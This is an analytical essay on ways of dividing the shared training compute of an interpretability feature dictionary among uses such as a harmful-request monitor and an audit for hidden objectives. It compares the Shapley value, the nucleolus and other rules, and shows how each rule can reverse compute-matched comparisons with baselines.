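Economists took up the Shapley value as an accounting method before anyone applied it to runways. In *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing* (1962), Martin Shubik examined what happens when a firm divides joint costs by convention and its managers act on the results. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls that the problem came up in consulting work for a chemical company. Several accepted ways of dividing overheads could lead independent divisions to make bad decisions. Shubik suggested treating Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions that a firm could use when deciding whether to invest, drop a product line or merge departments.

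Shubik calls the Shapley value "the combinatoric version of marginal analysis." Economists usually measure the cost of one more unit at a single point. The Shapley value is the average cost of adding a participant, taken over every order in which the participants could arrive. This makes it a compromise between the two extremes in the debate over dictionaries, which are charging a use nothing, as if it arrived after the dictionary was finished, and charging it the full stand-alone cost, as if it arrived first.

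In one of Shubik's examples, a brokerage firm has a communications network with a fixed cost of 100 and three customers, one of whom uses it twice as much as each of the others. The Shapley value charges all three the same, because the network costs 100 whichever of them it serves. For the same reason, the monitor's heavy traffic doesn't affect its charge.

Shubik expected the accounting of joint costs to become a breakthrough comparable to double-entry bookkeeping. In 1984 there were a few applications, including a method for dividing the costs of Cornell University's telephone system. But Biddle and Steinberg, who surveyed the accounting literature for a chapter of Young's book, concluded that methods from game theory had so far had little effect on what firms did.

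### Splitting one use into two

Shubik also noted that management decides how many participants there are. That gives management some control over the charges. Suppose the laboratory splits its monitor in two, as in the equal-shares example, with the same total baseline and own costs as before. Five uses now share stage 1, at a charge of 24 each, so the two monitors together are charged 48, up from 30. Their combined break-even charge is still 35, so the dictionary goes from winning to losing, although nobody has changed the dictionary, the monitor or the probe.

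Merging has the opposite effect. If the laboratory counts A and B as a single use, the cost of stage 1 is split among three uses at 40 each. The combined charge for A and B falls from 60 to 40, while C's charge rises from 270 to 280. This is C's break-even charge, so the dictionary no longer wins the dataset audit.

Young's data for Birmingham airport show how large the effect can be. In the published charges, each landing is a participant. A Fokker Friendship landing costs 4.86, and a Viscount landing, which needs a slightly more expensive runway, costs 5.66. If each of the 11 aircraft types were one participant instead, the 42 Fokker landings would cost about 143 each and the 9,555 Viscount landings about 0.74 each.

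The problem has limits, however. Because the charges are in the core, the monitors can never pay more than 120 between them, no matter how finely the laboratory divides them. Splitting all four uses in two would leave their total charges unchanged. The Shapley value can also be much less sensitive than an equal split. In Young's example of the lecturer who visits three cities, dividing the fare by talk instead of by city raises Boston's share from $180 to $270 under an equal split, but only from $105 to $123 under the Shapley value.

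A more direct answer is to divide the cost of each stage in proportion to weights assigned to the uses. If each half of the monitor has a weight of one half and the other uses have a weight of 1, each half's share is 15 and their total is 30 again. Unequal weights seem natural in Thomson's example of ranchers who share a ditch but irrigate different areas of land. Shapley used a weighted version to split the cost of a trip between a conference and a visit to Yale by the number of days at each place, and Shubik reports that both hosts paid.

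But somebody has to choose the weights, and the result depends heavily on them. If the weights are query volumes, the monitor is charged 70% of stage 1, or 84 GPU-hours, and the dictionary loses the comparison. If the weights are break-even charges, the monitor is charged less than 4 GPU-hours. Thomson reports a proof by Koster and colleagues that, for costs of this kind, the charges obtained by varying the weights make up the whole core. Weights can therefore correct for an arbitrary count of uses, but a researcher who is free to choose them can justify any charge in the core.

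### A rival in the core: the nucleolus

The nucleolus, which Schmeidler proposed in 1969, also selects a single set of charges. A group's saving is its stand-alone cost minus what its members pay. The nucleolus makes the smallest saving as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the running example, the charges are 40, 40, 260 and 860. The dictionary still wins for B and C and loses for D, but it now loses for the monitor, whose break-even charge is 35.

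Three groups determine a and b, the charges for A and B. Serving A and B alone would cost 120, so together they save 120 − a − b. Serving B, C and D without A would cost 1,200, and the three pay 1,200 − a, so they save a. In the same way, A, C and D save b. The three savings add up to 120, so the smallest can't be more than 40, and it reaches 40 only if a and b are both 40. Under the Shapley value, the smallest saving is 30.

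A similar calculation gives C's charge, c. With A and B paying 80, the group of A, B and C saves 520 − c, and the group of A, B and D saves c. The two savings are equal when c is 260, which leaves 860 for D.

The nucleolus has two advantages. It is in the core whenever a core exists, which matters for costs less regular than these. It is also consistent, so no subgroup has a reason to reopen the agreement. If some participants accept their charges and leave, and the others apply the same rule to what remains, the others' charges stay the same. Young considers this a strong argument in utility regulation, where a competitor could take customers who pay more than their stand-alone cost.

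The weakness of the nucleolus is that it can lower a participant's charge when costs rise. When the cost of the full Swedish water system increases by 4 million kronor, the nucleolus lowers Kävlinge's charge by 0.49 million, while the Shapley value adds about 0.67 million to each group's charge. Young proved that with five or more participants, no rule can always choose charges in the core and also guarantee that nobody pays less because a group they belong to has become more expensive.

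With nested stages the two aims don't conflict, and the Shapley value achieves both. The choice then depends on whether a use's charge is unaffected by the cost of stages it never needs, a property Thomson calls independence of at-least-as-large costs. Moulin and Shenker proved in 1992 that, for nested costs, only the Shapley value has this property while treating uses with equal needs equally. The nucleolus lacks it. If stage 2 took 16 GPU-hours instead of 480, the nucleolus would charge the monitor 34 instead of 40, and the dictionary would beat the probe.

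A comparison between a dictionary and a probe for detecting harmful requests shouldn't depend on the compute used for autoencoders on layers the monitor never reads. This favours the Shapley value as the charge for a single use. The monitor's result still depends on the choice of rule, though, because two reasonable rules put its charge 5 GPU-hours below and 5 GPU-hours above the break-even point.

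### When a use drops out

The Shapley charges assume that all four uses share the dictionary, but at a charge of 870 the laboratory would do better to run D's audit with test conversations. If it hasn't trained the dictionary yet, it can make that switch, but it then has to divide the cost of a smaller dictionary among the remaining uses.

| Uses still sharing | A | B | C | D | Uses that drop out |
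|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A, B, C and D | 30 | 30 | 270 | 870 | D |
| A, B and C | 40 | 40 | 520 | – | A and C |
| B | – | 120 | – | – | B |
| *Break-even charge* | *35* | *90* | *280* | *750* | |

Without D, stage 3 is unnecessary, but C is charged for all of stage 2, and three uses instead of four share the charge for stage 1. A and C now do better with their baselines, so they drop out. B would then be charged for all of stage 1, so it drops out too, and the laboratory trains nothing, even though building stage 1 for just A and B would have saved 5 GPU-hours.

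A paper that used Shapley charges for all four uses would report that the dictionary beats its baselines on three of the four tasks. Two of those wins depend on charging D 870 for the dictionary, even though the same paper says the dictionary shouldn't be used for D.

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, study this process as a way to make decisions. An organiser announces the charges, anyone who finds theirs too high leaves, and the organiser recalculates until nobody else wants to leave. With costs like these, Shapley charges never fall when somebody leaves, so nobody who has left would want to return. Participants also have no reason to lie about what the service is worth to them, even if they coordinate their answers. A false report can change who takes part, but the charges depend only on the costs and who remains.

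In exchange for honest reporting, the process sometimes rejects a worthwhile project. Moulin and Shenker show that, among budget-balanced methods that resist coordinated lying and meet a few basic conditions, the one based on the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss. For the running example's costs, the worst case arises when the break-even charges are just below 120, 60, 520 and 870. D, C, B and A then leave in turn, and the laboratory gives up a saving of almost 370 GPU-hours. If the uses were instead charged by a fixed order of arrival, starting with A, the worst-case loss would be almost 840. The actual loss in the example is only 5.

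### Budget balance or efficiency

As with the shared service that Groves studied, no method here can always get honest answers, recover costs exactly and serve the best set of participants. Giving up exact cost recovery leads to quite different charges. Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, show that only one method then always serves the best set, encourages honesty, never charges a negative amount and never makes anyone worse off for taking part. They call it the marginal cost pricing mechanism.

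In this method, each participant keeps the whole gain that its presence creates. Serving A and B saves 5 GPU-hours in total, and if either is removed, no set of uses saves anything. Each therefore creates a gain of 5, so A is charged 35 − 5 = 30 GPU-hours and B is charged 90 − 5 = 85. Both keep using the dictionary, but the charges total only 115, so the laboratory has to find the other 5 GPU-hours of stage 1 elsewhere.

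Each payment also equals the cost of stage 1 minus the amount the other team is willing to pay, which is 120 − 90 = 30 for A and 120 − 35 = 85 for B. Neither team can lower its own payment by lying, but they can lower both payments by colluding. If each claims that the dictionary is worth 120 GPU-hours to it, both payments fall to zero and the laboratory has to cover the full cost. Largely because of this weakness, Moulin and Shenker prefer methods that balance the budget. They find that neither approach has systematically smaller losses. In this example the losses are equal, since the Shapley method gives up a saving of 5 and marginal cost pricing leaves a deficit of 5.

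Researchers who compare methods in a paper usually measure the baselines themselves, so they don't need to persuade anyone to be honest. They can therefore use another approach that Young describes, which applies the Shapley value to the savings instead of the costs. Only groups that contain both A and B can save anything, and the most they can save is 5. A and B therefore get 2.5 each and are charged 32.5 and 87.5. The charges add up to 120, and both uses keep the dictionary.

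Like charging in proportion to benefit, charging the Shapley value can't independently test whether the dictionary beats the probe, because it never charges a use that shares the dictionary more than that use's break-even charge.

### Costs that nobody has measured

The general formula requires the cost of a dictionary for every possible group of uses. Four uses form 15 groups, and 20 uses form more than a million. Shubik considered the calculation laborious for more than five or six participants, unless the costs had a special structure. The arithmetic is easier now because a computer can average over a random sample of arrival orders. Finding the costs is harder, because almost all of them are for dictionaries that nobody has trained.

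The shortcut avoids most of this work because the laboratory needs only the cost of each stage and a list of the uses that depend on it. But the laboratory can get those lists wrong. The table shows the charges under two other plausible assumptions, with the total still at 1,200.

| Assumption | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 30 | 30 | 270 | 870 |
| A and B need only the first half of stage 1 | 15 | 15 | 285 | 885 |
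| D needs the transcoders but no autoencoders | 40 | 40 | 520 | 600 |
| *Break-even charge* | *35* | *90* | *280* | *750* |

The first alternative might apply if A and B could use a dictionary trained on less data, as the results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest for some tasks. C and D would then have to pay for the rest of stage 1 themselves. C's charge would rise to 285, and the dictionary would lose to the baseline on the dataset audit because of an estimate of how much data A and B need.

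The second alternative drops the simplifying assumption that transcoders require the earlier stages. If D needs only the transcoders, it is charged 600 GPU-hours, and the dictionary beats the baseline in the audit for hidden objectives. A and C are now charged more than their break-even amounts. This reverses the original result for every use except B, although the laboratory has spent the same 1,200 GPU-hours on the same three stages.

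## How the choice of rule reverses a compute-matched comparison

The table below compares the charges under each rule with the break-even charges from the running example. The dictionary beats the baseline on a use if the charge is lower than the break-even charge in the top row.

| Rule | A: monitor | B: steering | C: dataset audit | D: hidden objectives | Dictionary wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
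| *Break-even charge* | *35* | *90* | *280* | *750* | |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| Incremental cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | A, B, C, D |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 270 | 870 | A, B, C |
| Nucleolus | 40 | 40 | 260 | 860 | B, C |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 70.6 | 70.6 | 352.9 | 705.9 | B, D |
| Proportional to query volume | 840 | 240 | 60 | 60 | C, D |
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | D |
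| Proportional to benefit | 36.4 | 93.5 | 290.9 | 779.2 | None |
| Separable costs-remaining benefits | 37.8 | 97.3 | 302.7 | 762.2 | None |
| Full stand-alone cost | 120 | 120 | 600 | 1,200 | None |

The rules disagree about how many uses the dictionary wins, and which ones. It wins two uses under the nucleolus, under charges proportional to stand-alone cost and under charges proportional to query volume, but a different two each time. A laboratory that followed the Shapley value would use the dictionary for everything except the audit for hidden objectives, while one that followed equal shares would use it only for that audit.

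This happens because a budget-balanced rule can assign fewer GPU-hours to one use only by assigning more to another. Dividing by query volume assigns 840 GPU-hours to the monitor, which leaves so few for the two audits that the dictionary easily wins both comparisons.

Some combinations of wins are impossible. The break-even charges add up to 1,155, so with budget balance the dictionary can win at most three uses. The core narrows the possibilities further:

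- A and B together bear at most 120 GPU-hours in the core. The dictionary would lose both only if they bore at least 35 + 90 = 125, so it must win at least one of them.
- C and D together bear at least 1,080. The dictionary would win both only if they bore less than 280 + 750 = 1,030, so it must lose at least one of them.

Charging by query volume violates both limits, since the dictionary loses on A and B and wins on C and D. But the core doesn't determine the result for any single use. If we add the uses one at a time and charge each for the cost it adds, the dictionary wins on B and D in the order A, B, C, D, and on A, B and C in the reverse order. The results for A, C and D therefore depend on the order, and so does the result for B, since the dictionary loses on B when B is added first.

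A list of wins also omits the margins. The monitor is counted as losing whether its charge exceeds its break-even charge by 1.4 GPU-hours, as under the benefit rule, or by 805, as under the query-volume rule.

### The dataset audit at equal compute

In a compute-matched comparison, the charge for the dictionary determines how much compute the baseline gets. Take the dataset audit, and suppose that the dictionary method scores 0.90 on a test of how well an auditor finds unexpected patterns. Suppose also that the baseline, a language model prompted to read the data, has this score when it uses x GPU-hours:

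0.90 + 0.04 · log₁₀(x/300)

Both scores are invented. The baseline's score rises by 0.04 with each tenfold increase in compute and matches the dictionary method's score at 300 GPU-hours, its cost in the running example. The dictionary method's total compute is its own 20 GPU-hours plus the charge for the shared dictionary, and the baseline gets the same amount.

| Rule | Charge | Compute for each method | Baseline's score | Dictionary's lead |
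|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero or incremental cost | 0 | 20 | 0.853 | 0.047 |
| Proportional to query volume | 60 | 80 | 0.877 | 0.023 |
| Nucleolus | 260 | 280 | 0.899 | 0.0012 |
| Shapley value | 270 | 290 | 0.899 | 0.0006 |
| Proportional to benefit | 290.9 | 310.9 | 0.901 | −0.0006 |
| Equal shares | 300 | 320 | 0.901 | −0.0011 |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 352.9 | 372.9 | 0.904 | −0.004 |
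| Full stand-alone cost | 600 | 620 | 0.913 | −0.013 |

The dictionary leads whenever the charge is below 280, so the winners are the same as under the break-even rule. This holds for any baseline whose score keeps rising with compute.

If the experimenter ignores the compute used to train the dictionary, the dictionary leads by 0.047. If the experimenter counts all of it, the baseline leads by 0.013. Ignoring the training compute has the larger effect because the baseline's score depends on the logarithm of its compute. Reducing the baseline from 300 GPU-hours to 20 divides its compute by 15, while raising it to 620 only about doubles it.

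Among rules that count anywhere from none to all of the shared compute against the dictionary, the choice matters only if the baseline's score passes 0.90 somewhere between 20 and 620 GPU-hours. The dictionary would win under all of these rules if the baseline levelled off at 0.89, and lose under all of them if the baseline reached 0.91 with 20 GPU-hours. An experimenter can therefore run the baseline at 20 and 620 GPU-hours first, and worry about the rule only if the winner changes.

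### Differences smaller than the noise

Moving from the Shapley value to equal shares reverses the result of the dataset audit, but it changes the baseline's score by less than 0.002. Ordinary measurement noise is often larger than that. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran tests from SAEBench five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the five scores was therefore noise. If s is their standard deviation, the scores from two single runs must differ by at least

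t · s · √2 ≈ 3.93 s

to be reliably different at the 95% level. The factor √2 appears because both scores are noisy, and t, which is about 2.78 here, allows for having only five runs from which to estimate s.

The next table applies four of Chanin's thresholds to the dataset audit. A real audit would have its own noise, so the thresholds only indicate a plausible scale. The last column lists the charges at which the baseline's score is too close to 0.90 for single runs to distinguish the methods.

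| SAEBench measure | Smallest reliable difference | Charges that leave the audit undecided |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classification from one feature, 113 datasets | 0.004 | 218 to 358 |
| Classification from five features, 113 datasets | 0.008 | 169 to 455 |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 0.016 | 99 to 734 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, using 500 features | 0.086 | Every charge from 0 to 1,200 |

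With a threshold of 0.008, single runs could confirm that the dictionary wins if none of its training compute is counted or if that compute is divided by query volume, and that it loses if all of it is counted. The other rules leave the result undecided. With a threshold of 0.086, even ignoring the dictionary's training wouldn't produce a reliable difference.

Repeating the test narrows this range slowly. With S runs of each method, the threshold becomes t · s · √(2/S), where t also falls a little as S grows. If s is 0.002, as in the five-feature test, confirming the dictionary's lead of 0.0006 under the Shapley value would take about 90 runs of each method. Each pair of runs uses 20 GPU-hours for the dictionary method and 290 for the baseline, for a total of about 27,900 GPU-hours, more than 20 times the compute used for the dictionary itself.

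These thresholds also leave out training noise, since a second dictionary trained the same way would score slightly differently. *C²R* (2026), which compares several sparse autoencoder designs, gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.01 for an interpretability score over five independent runs. Chanin trained four similar designs with three random seeds each and found that, on several measures, each seed had a different best design.

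Comparing methods on the same items can reduce noise, because it removes variation in how hard the items are. Wu and colleagues compared methods concept by concept and still found no significant difference between the three best detection methods, whose average scores were within 0.004 of each other.

Instead of naming a winner when a result is this close, experimenters can publish the dictionary method's own compute, the baseline's score at several amounts of compute, the number of runs, and the range of charges that leaves the result undecided. For the dataset audit, with a threshold of 0.008, they would write that the dictionary does better at charges below 169 GPU-hours, that the baseline does better above 455, and that the experiment can't show which is better in between. Readers who prefer the Shapley value and readers who prefer equal shares would then both conclude that the audit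 is undecided.

The same caution applies to the break-even charges, because the baseline's score rises so slowly here that an error of 0.008 changes the compute the baseline needs to match the dictionary by a factor of about 1.6.

### A reversal in published figures

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, although it concerns training a model to reason rather than a safety task. The model attempts maths problems, and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. Two standard methods, GRPO and GSPO, give every token in an answer the same credit. SAEPO uses a feature dictionary to adjust the credit, giving a token more if its features resemble those in other correct answers to the same question and less if they resemble those in incorrect ones.

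Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at equal training time on the model Qwen3-1.7B. With the dictionary, the model reached GRPO's final accuracy in 1.35 hours instead of 5.66, and GSPO's in 1.75 hours instead of 5.68, all on one GPU. They also report that the dictionary itself took 8.1 GPU-hours to train, but their comparison starts the clock after that. The break-even charges are

GRPO: 5.66 − 1.35 = 4.31 GPU-hours

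GSPO: 5.68 − 1.75 = 3.93 GPU-hours

Suppose these two runs are the dictionary's only uses, although Zhao and colleagues also used it for programming tasks. If neither run is charged for the dictionary, it wins both comparisons. If each is charged the full 8.1, it loses both. If they split the charge equally, at 4.05 each, the dictionary beats GRPO but loses to GSPO. Charging 4.2 in the GRPO comparison and 3.9 in the GSPO comparison would let it win both, because the two break-even charges add up to 8.24, slightly more than the full 8.1.

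That small surplus depends on how one measures the baseline's time. Accuracy fluctuates during training, and the figure for SAEPO is the time at which it reached the target. GSPO without the dictionary had an accuracy of 21.6% after five hours and fell to 20.7% by the end, so it had already reached its final accuracy by the fifth hour. Counting five hours instead of 5.68 lowers the break-even charge for GSPO to 3.25. The two charges then add up to 7.56, so no budget-balanced rule would let the dictionary win both comparisons.

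### The price of a concept

Published prices allow a similar calculation in dollars. A narrow Gemma Scope dictionary has about 16,000 features. At Wu and colleagues' price of about $0.008 per concept for ReFT-r1, the same number of supervised concepts would cost

16,000 × $0.008 = $128

Suppose a dictionary costs $1,000 to train and nothing to use. It breaks even with the supervised method at

$1,000 / $0.008 = 125,000 concepts

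If each feature represents one concept, a dictionary with 16,000 features can't reach that number, so a team that paid $1,000 for one would have done better to buy supervised concepts. A dictionary with 131,072 features could reach it, but only if people wanted to use about 95% of them. Someone who downloads a dictionary is charged nothing, so the dictionary is cheaper from the first concept.

Other charges give results in between. If ten teams all need the whole dictionary, each pays $100 under the Shapley value and breaks even at 12,500 concepts. In general, the break-even point is the one-off cost divided by the saving per use, a formula that *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) applies to examples collected from an expensive model.

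*ReproBridge* (2026) uses the same formula with full charging. Its project spent $5,026 preparing materials from 36 research papers for reuse by AI agents. One round of work with the model Sonnet 5 costs $1,726 with the original materials and $1,317 with the prepared ones. The $409 saving recovers the preparation cost after 13 rounds. *ReproBridge* repeats the calculation for other models and charges the full $5,026 each time. If the cost were split equally between two models with the same saving, each would need only seven rounds to recover its share.

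The figure of 125,000 concepts leaves out the GPU time for training the supervised directions, since the $0.008 appears to cover only the training texts. In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 GPU cost $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, ten seconds of GPU time per concept would add about $0.0076, nearly doubling the cost of a supervised concept and lowering the break-even number to about 64,000.

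The assumed price of the dictionary matters just as much. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* reports 8.2 hours on an A100 for a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder. Those hours would cost about $22 at the price of the newer H100. At $0.008 per concept, the autoencoder would break even at about 2,800 concepts. Stage 1 of the running example takes 120 GPU-hours, so it would cost about $329 and break even at about 41,000 concepts.

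GPU prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. If each supervised concept still cost $0.008, that increase alone would raise the break-even number by 38%.

The comparison also omits the cost of labelling features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) estimates that having one language model explain a feature and another check the explanation costs about $0.0235, roughly three times the price of a supervised concept. A team that had to pay this for every concept would never break even, even if the dictionary were free. The simpler public labels would hardly change the result, since they cost roughly $0.0004 each on the assumptions used earlier for Gemma Scope.

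Chen and colleagues used a Gemma dictionary with 426,000 features, and explaining and checking all of them would cost about $10,000. They recommend first choosing the features that matter for a task and labelling only those. An average prompt produces about 5,190 feature activations, which would cost up to $122 to explain and check, compared with at most $2.35 for the 100 most important. Labelling then becomes part of the cost of each use instead of the shared cost.

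The calculation also assumes that the two methods work equally well, but ReFT-r1 did far better in Wu and colleagues' detection test than dictionary features chosen by their labels. A fair break-even point would use the price of a supervised method only as good as the dictionary, probably less than $0.008 per concept. Wu and colleagues found that ReFT-r1's results level off once it has enough training examples, and that its cost is proportional to the number of examples. With 72 examples instead of 144, a concept would cost about $0.004, and the dictionary would need 250,000 concepts to break even.

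## Comparing whole programmes without dividing the cost

In the running example, ten rules for dividing the dictionary's cost among its uses produce seven different sets of winning uses. Some accountants and economists would say the problem is dividing the cost at all. They would compare total costs instead, which in the example leads to a different plan from any of the ten rules.

### Shares that no measurement can confirm

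The accounting theorist Arthur Thomas attacked cost allocation in two monographs published in 1969 and 1974. Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, reports Thomas's conclusion that allocations are arbitrary and also "incorrigible", meaning that no fact could confirm or refute them.

Thomas argued mainly from depreciation, which spreads the price of an asset over the years a firm uses it. A firm can match the write-offs to the revenue the asset brings in, but this method fails when assets work together, because the firm can't tell how much revenue each one produced. In Callen's example, two projects cost less and earn more together than apart, and their joint depreciation in the first year is $227. The larger project's share is $178 if it comes first and $173 if it comes second. An equal split would give it $113.50, which Callen considers just as reasonable.

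The dictionary raises the same difficulty. The laboratory can confirm from its logs that training took 1,200 GPU-hours. It could train stage 1 separately to check that this takes 120, or leave out the transcoders to check that this saves 600. But no experiment could show that the harmful-request monitor's share (use A) is 30 GPU-hours, as under the Shapley value, rather than 40, as under the nucleolus, because both numbers fit everything the laboratory can measure.

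Callen replies that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies three simple axioms, so an accountant who accepts the axioms has grounds for rejecting every other allocation. But this doesn't provide the empirical check Thomas demands. People who disagree about how much to charge the monitor can also disagree about the axioms, and measurement can't settle that either. Callen concedes that without a uniquely justifiable method, Thomas is "probably correct."

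Another critic, Eckel, argued in 1976 that arbitrariness alone is no reason to stop allocating costs. Accountants could also redefine the purpose of their figures so that only one allocation method serves it. Few people who compare dictionaries with probes have stated a purpose precisely enough to single out one method.

Thomas also proposed a measure called the "range of ambiguity", which is how far the amount allocated to one recipient can vary with the method chosen. In the running example, the monitor's charge ranges from 0 to 840 GPU-hours. If the break-even charge were outside this range, every method would lead to the same verdict. But it is 35 GPU-hours, so the verdict depends on the method.

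### What full allocation did to American railways

Economists have objected more to the consequences of cost allocation than to its logic. In the subtitle of *How Arbitrary Is 'Arbitrary'?* (1987), Baumol, Koehn and Willig look forward to the "deserved demise of full cost allocation." In the same year, Willig and Baumol described what the practice had done to the railways in *Using Competition as a Guide*. The regulator estimated that more than a third of railway costs were fixed and common to many kinds of traffic. Willig and Baumol hold that no mechanical way of dividing such costs is both unique and based on economic logic.

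The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, divided their common costs anyway. It added a share of them to the direct cost of each type of traffic, and for years it barred railways from charging less than the total. As a result, railways often couldn't undercut trucks even where rail used fewer resources. Willig and Baumol cite estimates that between 1950 and 1980 the country wasted more than $1 billion a year by sending freight by road instead of rail, although this regulation had other faults too.

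The commission later turned the same figures into price ceilings, which did even more damage. Competition forced railways to carry some traffic for less than its allocated cost, and the ceilings stopped them from making up the difference on the rest. The charges added up to the total cost on paper, but the railways couldn't collect that much. The laboratory has a similar problem when it announces Shapley charges and the audit for hidden objectives (D) then drops out.

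A reader who rejects an existing dictionary because a paper counted its full training cost against it makes the same mistake as a shipper who sends freight by truck because of the price floor. The analogy is imperfect, since nobody has to pay the cost a research paper assigns.

From 1985, where a railway faced no effective competition, the commission used incremental cost as the lowest permitted price and stand-alone cost as the highest. Railways could set prices between these limits according to demand. The same two tests define the core, so even economists who reject full allocation accept limits on what each customer should pay.

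### Zimmerman's case for allocating anyway

Firms kept allocating costs despite such criticism. In Young's book, Biddle and Steinberg describe a survey in which 306 of 346 firms divided common costs among their divisions. A closer study of six of the firms found that changing the allocation method could change how the divisions ranked on performance. In 1979, the accounting researcher Jerold Zimmerman asked why rational people would allocate costs, and suggested two reasons.

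One argument was that a fixed overhead charge works like a tax, leaving a division's manager less to spend on perks. Biddle and Steinberg object that managers who can find work elsewhere need not accept such a tax, and that the tax would work equally well if there were no shared cost. The argument is therefore a reason to charge managers something, but not to base the amount on the cost of a shared service.

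Zimmerman's other reason for dividing shared costs was crowding. Suppose a university pays a fixed sum for a long-distance telephone line. An extra call adds nothing to the bill, but other staff have to wait until it ends. If nobody has measured the harm from these delays, charging callers a share of the line's cost can serve as a rough price for that harm and discourage overuse.

Any number of teams can copy a dictionary's files without making one another wait, so a charge for training would not prevent any crowding. But the GPUs that run the dictionary and the people who check its labels can become overloaded. If the monitor's traffic delayed the audit for hidden objectives, a charge per query might be useful, but its size should depend on the delay, not on how much compute the laboratory used for training. Biddle and Steinberg also describe a 1982 study of charges meant to represent the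 long-run cost of capacity, which found that standard allocations seldom led to efficient decisions in both the short and the long run.

Managers themselves usually gave a simpler reason for allocating common costs. In a survey of 123 large firms, most said they did it to remind division heads that these costs exist and that profits must cover them. Researchers who use free dictionaries would benefit from the same reminder, but a sentence stating the training cost would be enough.

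### Adding up the running example

To compare whole programmes, the laboratory adds up everything it would spend under each plan. If it runs all four uses on baselines, the total is

40 + 100 + 300 + 800 = 1,240 GPU-hours.

If it uses the dictionary for all four, the total is

1,200 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 50 = 1,285 GPU-hours.

The laboratory can also mix the methods. Each use is cheaper with the dictionary once the stages it needs have been built, so only four plans are worth considering, one for each amount of the dictionary the laboratory might build.

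| Stages built | Shared cost | Uses served by the dictionary | Their own costs | Baselines for the other uses | Total |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | None | 0 | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| 1 | 120 | A, B | 15 | 1,100 | 1,235 |
| 1 and 2 | 600 | A, B, C | 35 | 800 | 1,435 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1,200 | A, B, C, D | 85 | 0 | 1,285 |

The plan that uses the least compute is to build stage 1 for the monitor and for steering against sycophancy (B), and to use baselines for the two audits. It saves only 5 GPU-hours, or 0.4%, compared with using no dictionary, so a laboratory would reasonably treat those two plans as tied and choose between them on other grounds. The full-dictionary plan uses 50 GPU-hours more than the stage 1 plan.

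None of the ten rules selects A and B as the winners. Under the Shapley value, the dictionary wins three of the four comparisons, but a laboratory that followed those verdicts and built only what A, B and the dataset audit (C) need would have the most expensive plan in the table. Following equal shares would cost even more, at 1,690, because only D wins under that rule and the laboratory would build all three stages for one audit.

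The dictionary wins most uses at Shapley charges but still loses overall, because a count of wins leaves out the margins. It wins three uses by 5, 60 and 10 GPU-hours and loses the fourth by 120, a net loss of 45. Every rule with budget balance gives the same net loss, because the charges always add up to 1,200 and the break-even charges to 1,155. The choice of rule only changes how that loss is spread across the uses. Researchers who disagree about the rule can therefore still agree that the full programme uses 45 GPU-hours more than the baselines.

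### The break-even number of uses

Totals also show how often a team must use a dictionary to make it worth training. For similar uses that all need the same dictionary, the break-even number is again the one-off cost divided by the saving per use:

n* = shared cost / (baseline cost − own cost).

If a use's own cost is at least as high as its baseline cost, the dictionary never becomes the less expensive option, however many uses there are. The table gives n* for each use in the example, assuming the laboratory repeats only that use, on the same model, and builds only the stages required for it.

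| Use repeated | Shared cost | Saving each time | n* | Uses needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: harmful-request monitor | 120 | 35 | 3.4 | 4 |
| B: steering against sycophancy | 120 | 90 | 1.3 | 2 |
| C: dataset audit | 600 | 280 | 2.1 | 3 |
| D: audit for hidden objectives | 1,200 | 750 | 1.6 | 2 |

The audit for hidden objectives needs the most expensive dictionary, but two audits recover its cost because test conversations are so expensive. The monitor needs only a tenth as much training, but the laboratory would need four monitors to recover the cost because the monitor's probe is so cheap.

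For similar uses, a graph of total cost against the number of uses, n, consists of two straight lines. The baseline's line starts at zero and rises by the baseline cost with each use. The dictionary's line starts at the shared cost and rises more slowly, by the own cost. They cross at n*. If the graph shows cost per use instead, the dictionary's curve is

shared cost / n + own cost,

which falls towards the own cost as n grows. This does divide the shared cost, but the division is uncontroversial. When all the uses are alike, any budget-balanced rule that treats equal uses equally charges each one shared cost / n.

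When the uses differ, there may be no single break-even number. The next table lists the points for a graph of the running example. It adds the uses in alphabetical order, then a second audit for hidden objectives on the same model.

| Uses so far | Total with the dictionary | Total with baselines |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 125 | 40 |
| A, B | 135 | 140 |
| A, B, C | 635 | 440 |
| A, B, C, D | 1,285 | 1,240 |
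| A, B, C, D and a second D | 1,335 | 2,040 |

The dictionary takes more GPU-hours than the baselines for one use, slightly fewer for two, more for three and four, and far fewer for five. Each jump in its total comes from a new stage. A different order would change the intermediate points but not the last row, so whoever draws the graph should state the order. The result also depends heavily on the forecast number of uses, as the last row shows, where one additional audit turns a loss of 45 GPU-hours into a saving of 705.

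### Fixed and variable costs in machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers already report costs this way. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) divides the cost of an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, into fixed and variable costs. Fixed costs come from tuning the agent once for a type of task, for instance by searching for a good prompt. Variable costs arise each time the agent runs and depend on how much text it reads and writes.

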